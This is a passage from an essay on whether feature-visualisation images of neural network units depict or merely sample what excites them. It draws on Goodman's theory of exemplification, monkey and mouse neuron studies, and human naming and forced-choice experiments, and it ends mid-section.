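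The two researchers could reply that the prior has only moved from making the image to training the network. Engstrom and colleagues call adversarial training a prior, since somebody decided that the network should be insensitive to changes that people hardly notice. The reply also has mathematical support. According to *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), a 2023 proof showed that, for one way of measuring error, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty. The penalty is a kind of total variation, but it measures how much the network's outputs differ between nearby images, not how much neighbouring pixels differ.

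What the image is evidence of depends on whether the prior comes from the visualisation method or from the network's training. A penalty added during feature visualisation is not part of the network, so a detail that comes from the penalty is not evidence about the unit. Training changes the network itself. If adversarial training has made a unit respond to dogs' heads, that response is a property of the unit, and an image of a dog's head made without any further prior represents it correctly.

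The result does not carry over to ordinary networks. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, mostly present images from adversarially trained networks because those from ordinary ones are often hard to make sense of. That is reasonable for explaining the adversarially trained network, but a clear image from it is weak evidence about an ordinary network, because the two kinds can behave quite differently. In their tests, the ordinary network classified 74% of ImageNet photographs correctly and the adversarially trained one 61%.

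Adversarial training does not always produce legible images either. Salvatore and colleagues compare sample images from four networks with different degrees of resistance to attack. The most resistant network correctly classified 71% of images under attack, but only a few of its ten categories, such as horse, dog and deer, gave recognisable images, and the rest looked like noise. The recognisable images came from the categories whose confidently classified images varied in the fewest directions. The images were very small, and the search stopped as soon as the network classified an image confidently, which may partly explain why the results were worse than those of Engstrom and colleagues. With larger images, some categories began to yield distinct textures and parts of objects.

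### Adding and selecting

Most priors are the same for every unit, which is another reason to doubt that the prior supplies the object. Nguyen and colleagues used the same generator to produce candles for one output unit and castles for another. A prior can explain why both images look like photographs, but not why only one contains a candle. If two images are made with the same prior and the same starting point, any difference between them must come from the units.

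The prior may still affect which of several things a viewer sees. Suppose the activation of another four-pixel unit is the larger of x₁ + x₂ and x₃ − x₄. Two images of length 1 excite it most, (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71), each with activation 1.41. The earlier prior, which makes pixels 1 and 2 match and pixels 3 and 4 match, leaves the first image unchanged and rules out the second. A viewer who describes the unit from the remaining image correctly identifies one of the two patterns that excite it but misses the other.

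For real units, the prior probably both adds and selects. The cables seem to be a case of selecting, because stronger penalties produced an image that agreed with the training images, whereas the house was an addition. The part of the two researchers' claim that still holds is therefore that an image isn't reliable just because it is legible. The prior makes it possible for people to see an object, influences which object they see, and may supply some of its details. A viewer can't separate these contributions by looking at the image.

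Experiments can partly separate the prior's contribution from the unit's. If an object appears for many unrelated units, as the house did, it probably comes from the prior or the starting point. If it persists for one unit under quite different priors, it more likely comes from the unit. A more direct test is to remove the object from the image and measure the activation again, like setting pixel 3 to zero. This test matters most for VITAL's images, because VITAL uses different reference images for every unit. A candle in one image and a castle in another could come from the references, so the difference between the images may not show what the units contribute.

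## The view that the images are samples and not pictures

On the fourth view, a maximising image is one of the things that excite the unit, and it does not depict them. A researcher can measure how strongly an image excites a unit without deciding what anyone sees in it. Nobody appears to have defended this view in print, but researchers often use terms that suit it. *Feature Visualization* describes the method as "generating examples", and an example of a thing is an instance of it, which a picture of the thing usually isn't. The paper also places the method on a spectrum that runs from optimisation without a prior to photographs picked from a collection.

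### Goodman's swatch

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman distinguished samples from pictures in *Languages of Art* (1968). For Goodman, a portrait represents its sitter by denoting him, as a name denotes its bearer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought this did not depend on resemblance. A tailor's swatch refers in the opposite direction, from the object to its own properties, such as the colour and weave it shows the customer. Goodman called this exemplification, which *Goodman's Metaphorical Exemplification* sums up as "possession plus reference". A swatch must therefore be scarlet to exemplify scarlet, whereas a picture can represent a dog without being one.

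*Five Ways of (not) Defining Exemplification* sets out Goodman's two conditions. An object x exemplifies a label y only if

1. y applies to x, and
2. x refers to y.

If the label is "excites unit 143", the first condition requires only that a(x) be high, which a computer can check immediately. Noise made without a prior can meet it, and the photograph of the spoon does too.

The second condition is harder to apply, because Goodman did not make clear how a sample refers to something. A scrap of cloth on the workshop floor may have the same colour as the swatch in the tailor's book without being a sample of anything. A rival account, inspired by Paul Grice's work on communication, starts from the idea that someone who offers a sample gives evidence that does not depend on anyone's intentions. This account suits maximising images, since anyone who doubts the researcher can check by running the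 image through the network.

In *Reprogramming Sensory Habits*, Elliott (2025) interviewed the artist Tom White, whose *Atlas of Perception* presents images for about fifty components of SigLIP, a Google model trained on images and text. White applies such a check to every image, requiring it to be "self-activating", meaning that it has been shown to excite the component it stands for. He added names only afterwards, as nicknames, to avoid calling a component "Concept 1182". Unlike a label such as "dog head detector", a nickname identifies the component without making a claim about what excites it.

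A sample can also be a picture. A swatch of curtain fabric with a pattern of horses is a sample of the fabric, and people can see horses in it. Goodman's theory allows this. He held that a painting of Pegasus denotes nothing, because Pegasus does not exist, but that we can still classify it as a Pegasus picture. A maximising image might similarly be a dog picture without denoting any dog. A high activation therefore supports the claim that the image is a sample, but the claim that it is not a picture needs a separate argument.

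### Stripes, curves and abstract paintings

That argument is easiest to make for early layers, where many images consist of stripes or curves. A viewer who reports stripes doesn't need to see anything that isn't there, because the stripes are on the screen, just as the colour is in the swatch. For unit 97 in layer mixed4a, *Feature Visualization* shows four different curved patterns, all of which excite the unit. A viewer can describe what the patterns share without mentioning any object.

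According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wollheim denied that purely abstract paintings are depictions, because the experience of looking at them lacks the recognitional aspect of seeing-in. These paintings do not invite viewers to see one thing in front of another. Other abstract paintings do, even if they contain no familiar object. If a red bar seems to float in front of a grey field, for example, the viewer sees depth in a flat canvas.

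By this test, some images for early layers also invite seeing-in. An even field of stripes is like a purely abstract painting, but a single thick curve on a blurred background may look like a wire in front of a wall. The same pattern could produce either experience, because an image for a channel tends to repeat it across the frame and an image for one neuron tends to show it once. The apparent depth need not affect the unit's response. The curve detectors, for example, responded to simple drawings of curves.

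Unit 143 is a harder case, because its maximising image is not fur and so cannot be a sample of fur. But the spoon was not furry either, and the image can have a fur-like texture as literally as a photograph does. A defender of the sample view could say the same about dogs' heads. The network receives only grids of numbers, never a dog, and some grids have the arrangement that excites the unit. This seems right about what the unit responds to, but it leaves open how to describe the arrangement.

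### Images for living neurons

Neuroscientists call an image that strongly excites a neuron its preferred stimulus. Nguyen and colleagues trace the method of finding such images to the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from a cell in its primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The cell fired strongly when a bar of light appeared at certain positions and angles. This result can be explained without supposing that the bar depicted anything.

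Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, made images to excite neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a later visual area in which some neurons respond to faces or bodies. They could not calculate a gradient for a living neuron, so they used a genetic algorithm, which improves images by selection and random variation. The algorithm altered the codes that an image generator turned into images. Each experiment began with 40 random grey textures. A monkey looked at a fixed point while each image appeared for a tenth of a second, and the researchers counted how often the neuron fired. The program kept the ten codes whose images made the neuron fire most, and combined and altered codes to make 30 new ones. It repeated this for up to 250 rounds, over one to three hours.

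In 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys, the response to the synthetic images changed significantly, with average increases of 25 to 84 spikes per second in different animals. The researchers compared the strongest response to any synthetic image with the strongest response to any natural one. The difference was significant in 25 experiments, and in 24 of those the synthetic image produced the stronger response. They then tested the method on the primary visual cortex of a seventh monkey, where they could independently measure which stripe angles excited the neurons. The angles in the synthetic images agreed fairly well with these measurements, with an average correlation of 0.59.

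The images synthesised for one neuron repeatedly contained a brown shape with a smaller, rounded pink or brown area on top, dotted with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, five of the ten that excited this neuron most showed the head and torso of a monkey, so someone might see a monkey in the synthetic images. But other synthetic images that contained no identifiable object could also excite their neurons strongly. The sample view explains this easily, since a stimulus can be effective whether or not anyone sees something in it.

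In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and their colleagues recorded more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of five mice while the animals viewed 5,000 photographs. They trained a network to predict the responses, followed its gradient to make an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse, and showed these images to the same neurons on later days. Many of the images had sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, rather than the Gabor patterns (soft-edged patches of stripes) that researchers had commonly expected such neurons to respond to best.

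The researchers compared each synthetic image with several alternatives for the same neuron. The linear pattern came from a simpler model that only weights and adds up pixel values. The table shows how many neurons had a statistically significant difference.

| Rival image | Neurons tested | Stronger response to synthetic image | Stronger response to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pattern | 750 | 228 | 10 |
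| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to the same area | 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 62 | 11 |

The synthetic images clearly did better than the alternatives overall, but for most neurons the difference from the photographs was not significant. The researchers had selected neurons with reliable responses that their models predicted reasonably well. The best cropped photographs closely resembled the synthetic images, which suggests that the corners and strokes are common in natural scenes and not peculiar to the method.

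### Which properties count

A tailor's swatch is a sample of its colour and weave, but not of its size or zigzag edge. Customers know which properties to ignore because they know how tailors use swatches. No comparable custom exists for maximising images. Nothing in the image for unit 143 shows that it is a sample of fur-like strokes rather than of eyes. Calling it a sample of "things that excite unit 143" avoids the problem, but the researcher already knows that the image excites the unit, and she needs to know which of the image's properties do so.

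Goodman's work makes this objection harder to answer. He thought that almost any visible property of a picture can matter, including the thickness of a line and even the quality of the paper, so treating the image as a picture would not narrow the choice. He also raised a puzzle about generalising from examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* explains. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", an invented term for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit these emeralds, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Likewise, any set of images that excite a unit will fit many descriptions.

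In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) evolved images for the same neurons in monkeys with two generators, one that tends to produce textures and one that produces realistic objects. For one site in the inferior temporal cortex, the first generator produced a brown curved surface and the second a bird-like creature on grass. Both images excited the site about equally. A viewer who saw only the second would probably say "bird", but the researchers think the site responded to a curved edge, which also appeared in the bird's neck.

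Across many sites, the researchers estimated which regions of each image best explained the response. The regions for the two generators matched better when the images came from the same site, with a median correlation of 0.13 compared with 0.004 for different sites. Even the same-site match was weak, so it supports the idea that the images share local features but doesn't show that every pair does.

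The natural reply to the objection is to apply the test that exposed pixel 3 in the four-pixel example to one property P at a time:

effect of P = a(x) − a(x′)

where x′ is the same image as x except that P has changed. If the effect is close to zero, the unit's response to this image does not depend on P, and there is no reason to treat the image as a sample of P.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, did something similar with neurons in mice. For each neuron, they made 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but that their model predicted would each produce at least 85% of the response to the best image. In the real neurons, these images produced 75% of that response on average. Other synthetic images that were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, produced only 55% of the response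 to the varied ones. Large changes to some properties of an image therefore affected the response less than smaller changes to others.

For many neurons, one part of the image had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a particular texture. Hiding the fixed part of the best image reduced the response to 74%, and hiding the textured part reduced it to 33%. Replacing the texture with one that suited another neuron also reduced the response. Such an image is a sample of the texture rather than of the particular piece it shows.

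The tests can also show that a property matters even though a customer would ignore it in a swatch. Ponce and colleagues recorded neurons in two monkeys while showing the animals three synthetic and three natural images at different positions, sizes and rotations. These changes disturbed the rank order of a neuron's responses more for the synthetic images than for the natural ones. A researcher therefore cannot assume that the size of a maximising image is irrelevant.

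Wang and Ponce varied images more systematically. After evolving an image with the object generator, they changed its code along one direction at a time and recorded

r(α) = f(G(z* + αv))

Here z* is the final code, v is a direction in the space of codes, α is the distance moved, G is the generator and f is the neuron's response. Moving along 445 of the 1,088 directions changed the response significantly. When the evolution had raised the firing rate strongly, the response followed a bell-shaped curve along 52% of the significant directions. But moving in one direction can change several visible features at once, so the method does not always isolate a property that a person could name.

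Changing properties one by one can also miss combinations. Ponce and colleagues mention earlier work on cells that respond to features such as eye size, but only weakly outside a face. Tests that start from one image may overlook other things that excite the unit. For example, two patterns equally excite the four-pixel unit described earlier, but small changes to one pattern would not reveal the other. Researchers therefore need to repeat the tests on several images.

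### A standard for samples

These tests bring back a standard of correctness, but it selects from the properties of the image, including ones people cannot see, whereas Wollheim's selects from what viewers can see in a surface. The noise that excites a unit may have such an unseen property, which would make it a good sample even though it depicts nothing.

A researcher can describe stripes by their angle and width, so she does not need seeing-in. She has no such measurements for a unit that responds to dogs' heads in any pose. She may only be able to say that the images look like dogs' heads, which she recognises by seeing a dog's head in them. Another network could sort the images, but it would probably have learned the category from photographs that people had labelled. The maximising image may still be a sample, but people would need seeing-in to say what it is a sample of.

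## Do viewers see the same object, and does the unit respond to it?

If people have to see a dog's head in a maximising image before they can say what excites the unit, it matters how often they see any object in such images, whether different people see the same one, and whether the unit responds to that object in photographs. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied all three questions for 3,299 units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. Theirs appears to be the most direct published test.

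### Naming objects in images for 3,299 units

The researchers tested all 256 channels of conv5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and half of the 4,096 units in the next layer, fc6. Both are hidden layers, which lie between the image and the output. They also tested 995 of the 1,000 output units, each of which stands for one ImageNet category, and left out the other five by mistake. For each unit, they used an image generator to make 100 maximising images and arranged them in a 10-by-10 grid.

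Five or six paid volunteers looked at each panel and said whether they could find several examples of the same everyday object, animal or place in it. If they could, they named it in simple terms ("fish" rather than "goldfish"). The researchers had trained them to answer "no" when a panel's images shared only a colour, a shape or a texture. If at least 80% of a panel's viewers said "yes", the researchers compared the names they gave with each other, with the category of the photograph that excited the unit most, and with the category that had the highest average activation. The last three columns of the table cover only the units that reached 80%.

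| Layer | "Yes" responses | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Viewers agreed on the name | Name matched the most activating photograph | Name matched the category with the highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 89.5% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 80.4% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

For the hidden layers, nearly four in five answers were "no", so on most of these panels most viewers reported no common object. Viewers reported one much more often for the output units. This is expected, because the network learned each output unit from photographs that people had already sorted into a category. The same generator produced all the panels, so the generator alone can't explain the difference between the layers.

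The "yes" answers for hidden units were not random, however. Suppose each viewer had said "yes" to an arbitrary 21.7% of the conv5 panels. With five viewers per panel, the chance that at least four would say "yes" to the same one is

5 × 0.217⁴ × 0.783 + 0.217⁵ ≈ 0.009

which comes to about two of the 256 units. The actual number was about 11. Some panels really did look more like objects than others, although there were few of them.

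The instructions in this experiment ruled out textures and shapes, so a viewer who saw fur or curves in every image on a panel had to answer "no". The researchers' final description of unit 143 in GoogLeNet, as responding to fur texture, would have counted as a failure to find an object, and so would every correct description of a curve detector. The low figures are therefore evidence against the habit of naming hidden units after objects, but they do not show how often people could have given a correct description of another kind. They also fit the view that many maximising images are samples of a texture or pattern.

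### Agreement and correctness

All the viewers of the panel for unit 183 in conv5 saw an object in it, which they called "dogs". The photograph that excited the unit most supports their answer, since it showed a flat-coated retriever. But the category that excited the unit most on average was "monitor", so judging by the averages, it would be a mistake to call the unit a dog detector.

Across the conv5 units that reached the threshold, viewers agreed on a name 89.5% of the time, but the name matched the most activating photograph only 34.1% of the time. The gap was about as wide in fc6. Viewers can all see the same thing in a set of images while the unit responds to something else, as people looking at pure noise can share a tendency to see male faces. A popular vote like the one Newall imagines would have been a poor guide to the photographs that most activated these units.

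Agreement still has some value as evidence, because if a unit responds to one kind of thing and two viewers give incompatible names, at least one of them is wrong. This does not hold for polysemantic units, for which "cat" and "car" may both be right.

The figures for correctness are less precise than those for agreement. Only about 11 conv5 units reached the threshold, so 34.1% represents roughly four units. Gale and colleagues give it a standard error of 14.4 percentage points. The fc6 figure is based on about 63 units and is more reliable. The scoring was also generous. For one fc6 unit, some viewers wrote "green peppers" and others "apples", and the researchers counted these as the same broad answer. The photograph that excited this unit most showed a Granny Smith apple. Stricter scoring would have lowered the agreement and perhaps the correctness too.

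A more serious problem is that one photograph's category is a crude measure of what a unit responds to. The category describes the whole photograph, but a unit in conv5 responds to parts of it. ImageNet also has no category for many things that people might correctly name, such as an eye, so a viewer who saw eyes in every image could be right about the unit and still fail to match any category.

Averages can also mislead. Many units output zero for most photographs, so a category can have a high average relative to the others because fewer of its photographs produce a zero. One unit in fc7, the layer after fc6, scored highest for "maypole", with "chainsaw" almost level, on a measure that compares the average for one category with the average for all the rest. But among the photographs that excited this unit most strongly, the most common category was "orangutan", at only 14%. These results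 involved no human viewers. If the measures of what a unit responds to disagree with one another, a mismatch between what viewers see and one of those measures cannot show that the viewers were wrong.

Unit 1199 in fc6 best illustrates the researchers' view. Of the 60 photographs that excited it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so it would normally be called a "monarch butterfly detector". The researchers then looked for the activation level that best separated monarchs from everything else. More than 99% of the photographs above that level showed something else, and 5.8% of the monarchs did not excite the unit at all. The first figure partly reflects how rare monarchs were. Only 1,241 of the 721,536 photographs showed them, so even a small proportion of the rest would easily outnumber them. But the unit was also inactive for dozens of monarchs and active for thousands of photographs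 of other things, so it does not simply respond to monarchs. Gale and colleagues conclude that it responds to some unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other categories.

Their conclusion changes what would count as a correct reading of the image. If the unit responds to an orange-and-black pattern, for example, a viewer who sees a butterfly has seen something that often appears with the pattern, but the pattern itself would be the better answer. Viewers could not have given that answer in the naming task because they were asked to name objects.

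Nobody seems to have repeated the naming task at this scale on a network newer than AlexNet. The researchers did examine units that an automatic method had labelled as bus detectors in two later networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. For each unit, at least 40 of the 100 photographs that excited it most showed something other than a bus. This suggests that object names can also be misleading in other networks, and when they come from an automatic method rather than from people looking at synthetic images. It doesn't show how often people would see objects in the newer networks' maximising images.

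### What a list of options does

The results look very different when researchers give viewers a list of names to choose from. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) used 48 images that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to make AlexNet confidently report objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. These images are closely related to maximising images for output units, although most look like abstract patterns. The researchers told about 200 people that a machine had given each image a surprising name, and asked them to guess it from two options, AlexNet's answer and a name drawn at random from the rest of the set. People chose AlexNet's answer 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

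The researchers saw that this might mean very little, since somebody could prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because bagels are golden. So they replaced the random option with the network's own second choice, which for the golden blob was "pretzel". People still tended to pick the first choice. In further versions, viewers saw all 48 names at once, and one group answered the question "What is this?" instead of guessing what a machine had said. About nine people in ten picked the network's answer more often than chance.

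Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and found that "nine people in ten" was misleading. With 48 images and 48 names, a person who guesses will match the network about once. The original count treated everyone with two or more matches, and half of those with exactly one, as better than chance, so 45% of people guessing at random would have been included. On average, people matched the network on about 10% of the images, where chance is 2%. None of the 335 people who saw the full list matched it on half of the images or more. The network's answer was typically people's ninth or tenth most popular choice, and on 21 of the 48 images agreement was no better than chance.

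A few images accounted for much of the agreement. The one for "chainlink fence" plainly looks like a chain-link fence. Others have a feature, such as a colour or a repeated rectangle, that fits the network's answer and several other answers equally well.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested how the answer options affected agreement with the network. They showed two groups the same ten of the images, each with four possible labels, one of which was the network's. For one group of 100 people, the other three labels were drawn at random. For the other group, the researchers picked three objects that shared some visible feature with the image. For example, the network classified an image with a glowing orange curve as a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time with the random alternatives and 28.5% with the competing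 ones, where guessing would give 25%.

Neither list gives a neutral measure. Random alternatives make the task easy, because a viewer can often rule out three of them by colour alone. The competing alternatives were chosen to tempt people, and researchers could probably find plausible rivals for many ordinary sketches too if they looked hard enough. But the network assigned "volcano" more than 99% confidence with all of the rivals available to it. Whatever it was responding to did not single out a volcano for human viewers.

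The same researchers also tried 20 images that at least nine out of ten different networks classified in the same way. When choosing between competing names, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than expected by chance. They agreed with each other more than with any network, so people share ways of interpreting odd images that the networks do not. The naming study of AlexNet's hidden units found a similar gap between agreement and correctness, although this task used output units and fixed options.

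Zhou and Firestone do not claim that people spontaneously recognised the objects. They point out that labels also help people to recognise ordinary objects in blurred or degraded pictures, and that a network is also limited to a list of labels. They add that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog, and that their images look like bagels and pinwheels only in the first way. Participants could not report this difference because they had to pick a name in either case, and the network has no output for it.

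A person who chooses "volcano" from a list may see a volcano erupting in the image, or she may see only an orange curve against the dark and reason that volcanoes are the most orange thing on the list. Her choice is the same in both cases, so it doesn't establish seeing-in. Free naming is a better test because the viewer has to come up with the object herself, though she may still name an object only to describe a colour or texture it has.

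### Images for neurons that respond to faces

Free naming and lists of options come together in an experiment by Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*. They used the method that Ponce and colleagues had developed for making images to excite neurons in monkeys, and they concentrated on neurons that respond to faces. To select these, they calculated

selectivity = (response to faces − response to other objects) / (response to faces + response to other objects)

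and required a value above 0.5, which usually means a response to faces more than three times as strong as the response to other objects. The synthetic images excited these neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did. The researchers then showed people 39 images made for face neurons and 47 made for neurons that did not prefer faces.

When people described each of the face neurons' images in one word, only 4% of their answers were "face". The most common answer was "monkey", at 14%. When people chose from five categories that included "face", they picked it 44% of the time. When asked directly whether there was a face in the image, they said "yes" 19% of the time. How often people seem to see faces in these images therefore depends heavily on how they are asked.

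The 4% figure probably understates slightly how often people saw a face. People seldom wrote "face" for real photographs of faces either, because they preferred words such as "woman" or "girl". Some of those who wrote "monkey" may also have seen a face. The other tests didn't depend on which word people chose, and they still suggest that the images only weakly resemble faces. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated how face-like the images were at 1.6 on average, compared with 4.9 for photographs of faces. When the researchers asked them to click on the mouth, their clicks were much more scattered than for photographs.

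This study is more informative than most because it includes two comparisons. First, the researchers had the generator redraw photographs of faces in its own style, and people said these contained a face 84% of the time. The generator could therefore produce a recognisable face, so its strange style does not explain why people rarely saw one in the face neurons' images. Second, the images for the other neurons provide a baseline. For these, people chose "face" 27% of the time when it was on the list, and answered "yes" to the direct question 11% of the time. Much, but not all, of the 44% and the 19% for the face neurons' images therefore has nothing to do with those neurons' preference for faces. People also wrote "monkey" more often for the face neurons' images (14%) than for the others (3%).

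These neurons responded to faces, but most viewers did not see a face in the images that excited them. With many of AlexNet's hidden units, by contrast, viewers agreed on an object that the unit did not clearly respond to. The two-part standard that treats the unit like the scene before a camera also requires that viewers can see the object, so under that standard a face would not be the right thing to see in most of the neurons' images. Bardon and colleagues conclude that face neurons respond to visual features that tend to occur in faces, and not to faces as such. They warn that they tested people with images for monkeys' neurons, and that a monkey might see more of a face in them.

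### Newer methods from 2025 and 2026

As part of a study, Görgün and colleagues, whose VITAL method imitates the activations of real photographs, asked 58 people to each describe nine synthetic images in a word or short phrase. A language model scored how close each description came to the name of the category, on a scale where 1 means the same. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than those of two rival methods, so the choice of method strongly affects whether people can name the object.

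However, the naming task covered only output units, on which people had already done well in 2020. For units inside the network, participants saw photographs that excited the unit and rated how well the synthetic image matched them. VITAL uses photographs of this kind to make its images, so one would expect a good match, and it does not show that someone who had not seen the photographs would have named the right thing. The researchers also report that participants had low confidence for some inner units.

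Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, also give up the search for the image with the highest activation. Their program draws a range of images, choosing each image x with a probability proportional to

p(x) · e^(β·s(x))

where p(x) is how likely x is as a natural image, s(x) is the activation, and β sets how strongly the activation counts. If β is zero, the program produces ordinary images that have nothing to do with the unit, and as β grows, images that excite it become more common. The method therefore shows a viewer the sort of natural image that the unit favours, where older methods show an extreme case. They tried it on features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, each of which can involve many units.

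Images made in this way would suit a repeat of the naming task, because viewers would be describing what a unit favours among natural images. Checking whether their descriptions were right would still require a separate test on other images.

### Untrained networks and random directions

No naming study appears to have included images made from an untrained network, which would be the most useful control. Such a network has the same layers and connections as the trained one, but its weights are random, so none of its units can have learned to respond to dogs. Researchers could make panels for its units with the same generator and mix them in with the others. If viewers reported a common object in about a fifth of those panels as well, the 21% for AlexNet's hidden layers would reflect only the generator and people's readiness to see things. If the figure were close to zero, training would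 have to account for most of what viewers saw.

A related control would use random directions in the trained network. Each image would be made to maximise a randomly weighted sum of many units' activations. If people could name objects in these images as easily as in images made for single units, there would be little reason to think that single units correspond to things people have names for. No published naming study seems to have tried this either.

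*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) reports that an untrained network can generate convincing textures, which become more organised as the program uses more layers. The paper points out that if a visualisation works just as well on an untrained network, we can use it to learn about the network's architecture but not about what training has added. However, the program reproduced the statistics of an existing texture rather than maximising a unit's response, so the recognisable content came from outside the network. The study also did not ask people to name what they saw.

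Researchers have run such controls on language models, with results that seem to conflict. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. Another model automatically wrote an explanation of each component, and each explanation was scored on how well it worked. The results seemed meaningful for the untrained models too. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features directly in the models' activations and found almost none without training. In two of three untrained models, none of 175 features reached the required score. In the third, 11 did, and a further search found only one candidate, which responded to unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed".

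The two papers used different methods, and their findings are compatible. The 2025 paper claims only that a good average score does not prove that the features are interesting, and the 2026 paper shows what one can learn by looking at the features themselves. For maximising images, the equivalent of the average score is the percentage of panels in which viewers report an object. That percentage could be similar for trained and untrained networks even if the objects made sense for only one of them, so a control experiment would also have to check whether the units respond to the objects viewers name.

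The closest existing control with human viewers comes from a different task, in which people choose which of two photographs excites a unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) replaced the images meant to inform people about the unit with images that carried little or no information about it. If people still chose correctly more than half the time, they must have relied on something other than understanding the unit.

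## Do the images tell people how a unit responds to photographs?

A person may learn something about a unit from its maximising images even if she cannot name what they show. Psychologists can test this with a forced choice. The participant studies some reference images for a unit, then must pick which of two new photographs she thinks excites it more. Someone who guesses every time will be right on about 50% of trials. The correct answer comes from measuring the unit's activations, so nobody has to decide whether "dog" or "fur" describes the unit better.

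The same task can be done with natural reference images, which are photographs that strongly excite the unit. These are much easier to obtain, since a researcher only has to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest activations. If people learn as much from them, there has to be another reason to make synthetic images.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, gives a simple measure of how much an explanation helps:

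utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Here P is the proportion of correct predictions, and the explanation is the set of reference images. The second term matters because people sometimes do better than chance without any reference images.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were the first to set people this task for units in a network's intermediate layers. They studied GoogLeNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN), and made maximising images with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In the main version, one side of the screen showed nine images that strongly excited a unit, and the other showed nine that drove its activation as low as possible. Between them were two photographs, one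 from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. Participants chose one, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then saw the correct answer. The researchers used such extreme photographs to find out how well people could do under the best conditions.

In Experiment I, ten people chose correctly on 82% of trials with maximising images as references and on 92% with photographs. Without any reference images they were close to chance, so maximising images improved accuracy by roughly 32 percentage points and photographs by 42. With photographs, participants were also more confident when they were right, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was wider in Experiment II, where 23 people scored 72% with maximising images and 91% with photographs. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and did not expect them to help more than the maximising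 images.

The usual argument for feature visualisation is that it separates what excites a unit from what merely accompanies it, so we would expect the opposite result. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that excite it most would probably show birds, so they would also include beaks, claws and blue sky.

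But a viewer who mistakes the feather unit for a bird unit would still do very well in the forced choice. The correct photograph comes from the top of the same ranking as the natural reference images, so it would probably show a bird too, and she could match bird with bird. Borowski and colleagues considered the objection that this gives photographs an unfair advantage, and replied that natural images are the right test because people mainly want explanations of how units behave on natural images. This justifies their choice of test, but it does not show that participants who saw photographs knew what excited the unit.

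In Experiment II, the participants who knew about feature visualisation, or at least about convolutional networks, did no better than the lay people, although *Curve Detectors* calls reading maximising images a skill. The researchers also compared randomly chosen units with hand-picked ones, most of them taken from examples that *Feature Visualization* presents as easy to interpret. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten participants, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage, though probably not a large one.

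When asked how intuitive the maximising images seemed as an explanation of photographs that excited the same unit, participants gave very different ratings, neutral on average. After the experiment, the ratings had improved significantly for only one of three units. In conversation, participants said that some images made sense and others matched no concept they could understand. Four trusted their gut feeling more than further thought, and a few found the images exhausting. The images for the units that people found easy seemed to contain clear shapes or parts of objects. Even so, the researchers were often surprised that participants had picked the correct photograph, and could not explain how they had done it.

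### Succeeding by elimination

One possible explanation is that participants ruled out the wrong photograph and chose the other. If the images that excite a unit least all show ears of corn, and one of the two photographs shows corn, the other must be the answer. Three participants said the low-activation images were important to their decisions.

The control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* measures how often people can choose correctly by elimination. Participants saw the photographs that excited each unit least, but no informative ones from the top of its range. They still chose correctly on 60.0% of trials for units of ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (46 people), both significantly above 50%. Because these baselines differ, raw scores for different networks are not comparable. In the ordinary version of the task, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and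 80% for the transformer, but the transformer's score was further above its baseline.

Borowski and colleagues also tested people with a single strongly exciting image and no weakly exciting ones. People still chose correctly on about 64% of trials when that image was a maximising image and 73% when it was a photograph, so elimination does not explain all of their success. This condition is the closest to ordinary practice, since many publications show just one maximising image for each unit, and the 64% is much lower than the 82% from Experiment I.

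### Covering part of a photograph

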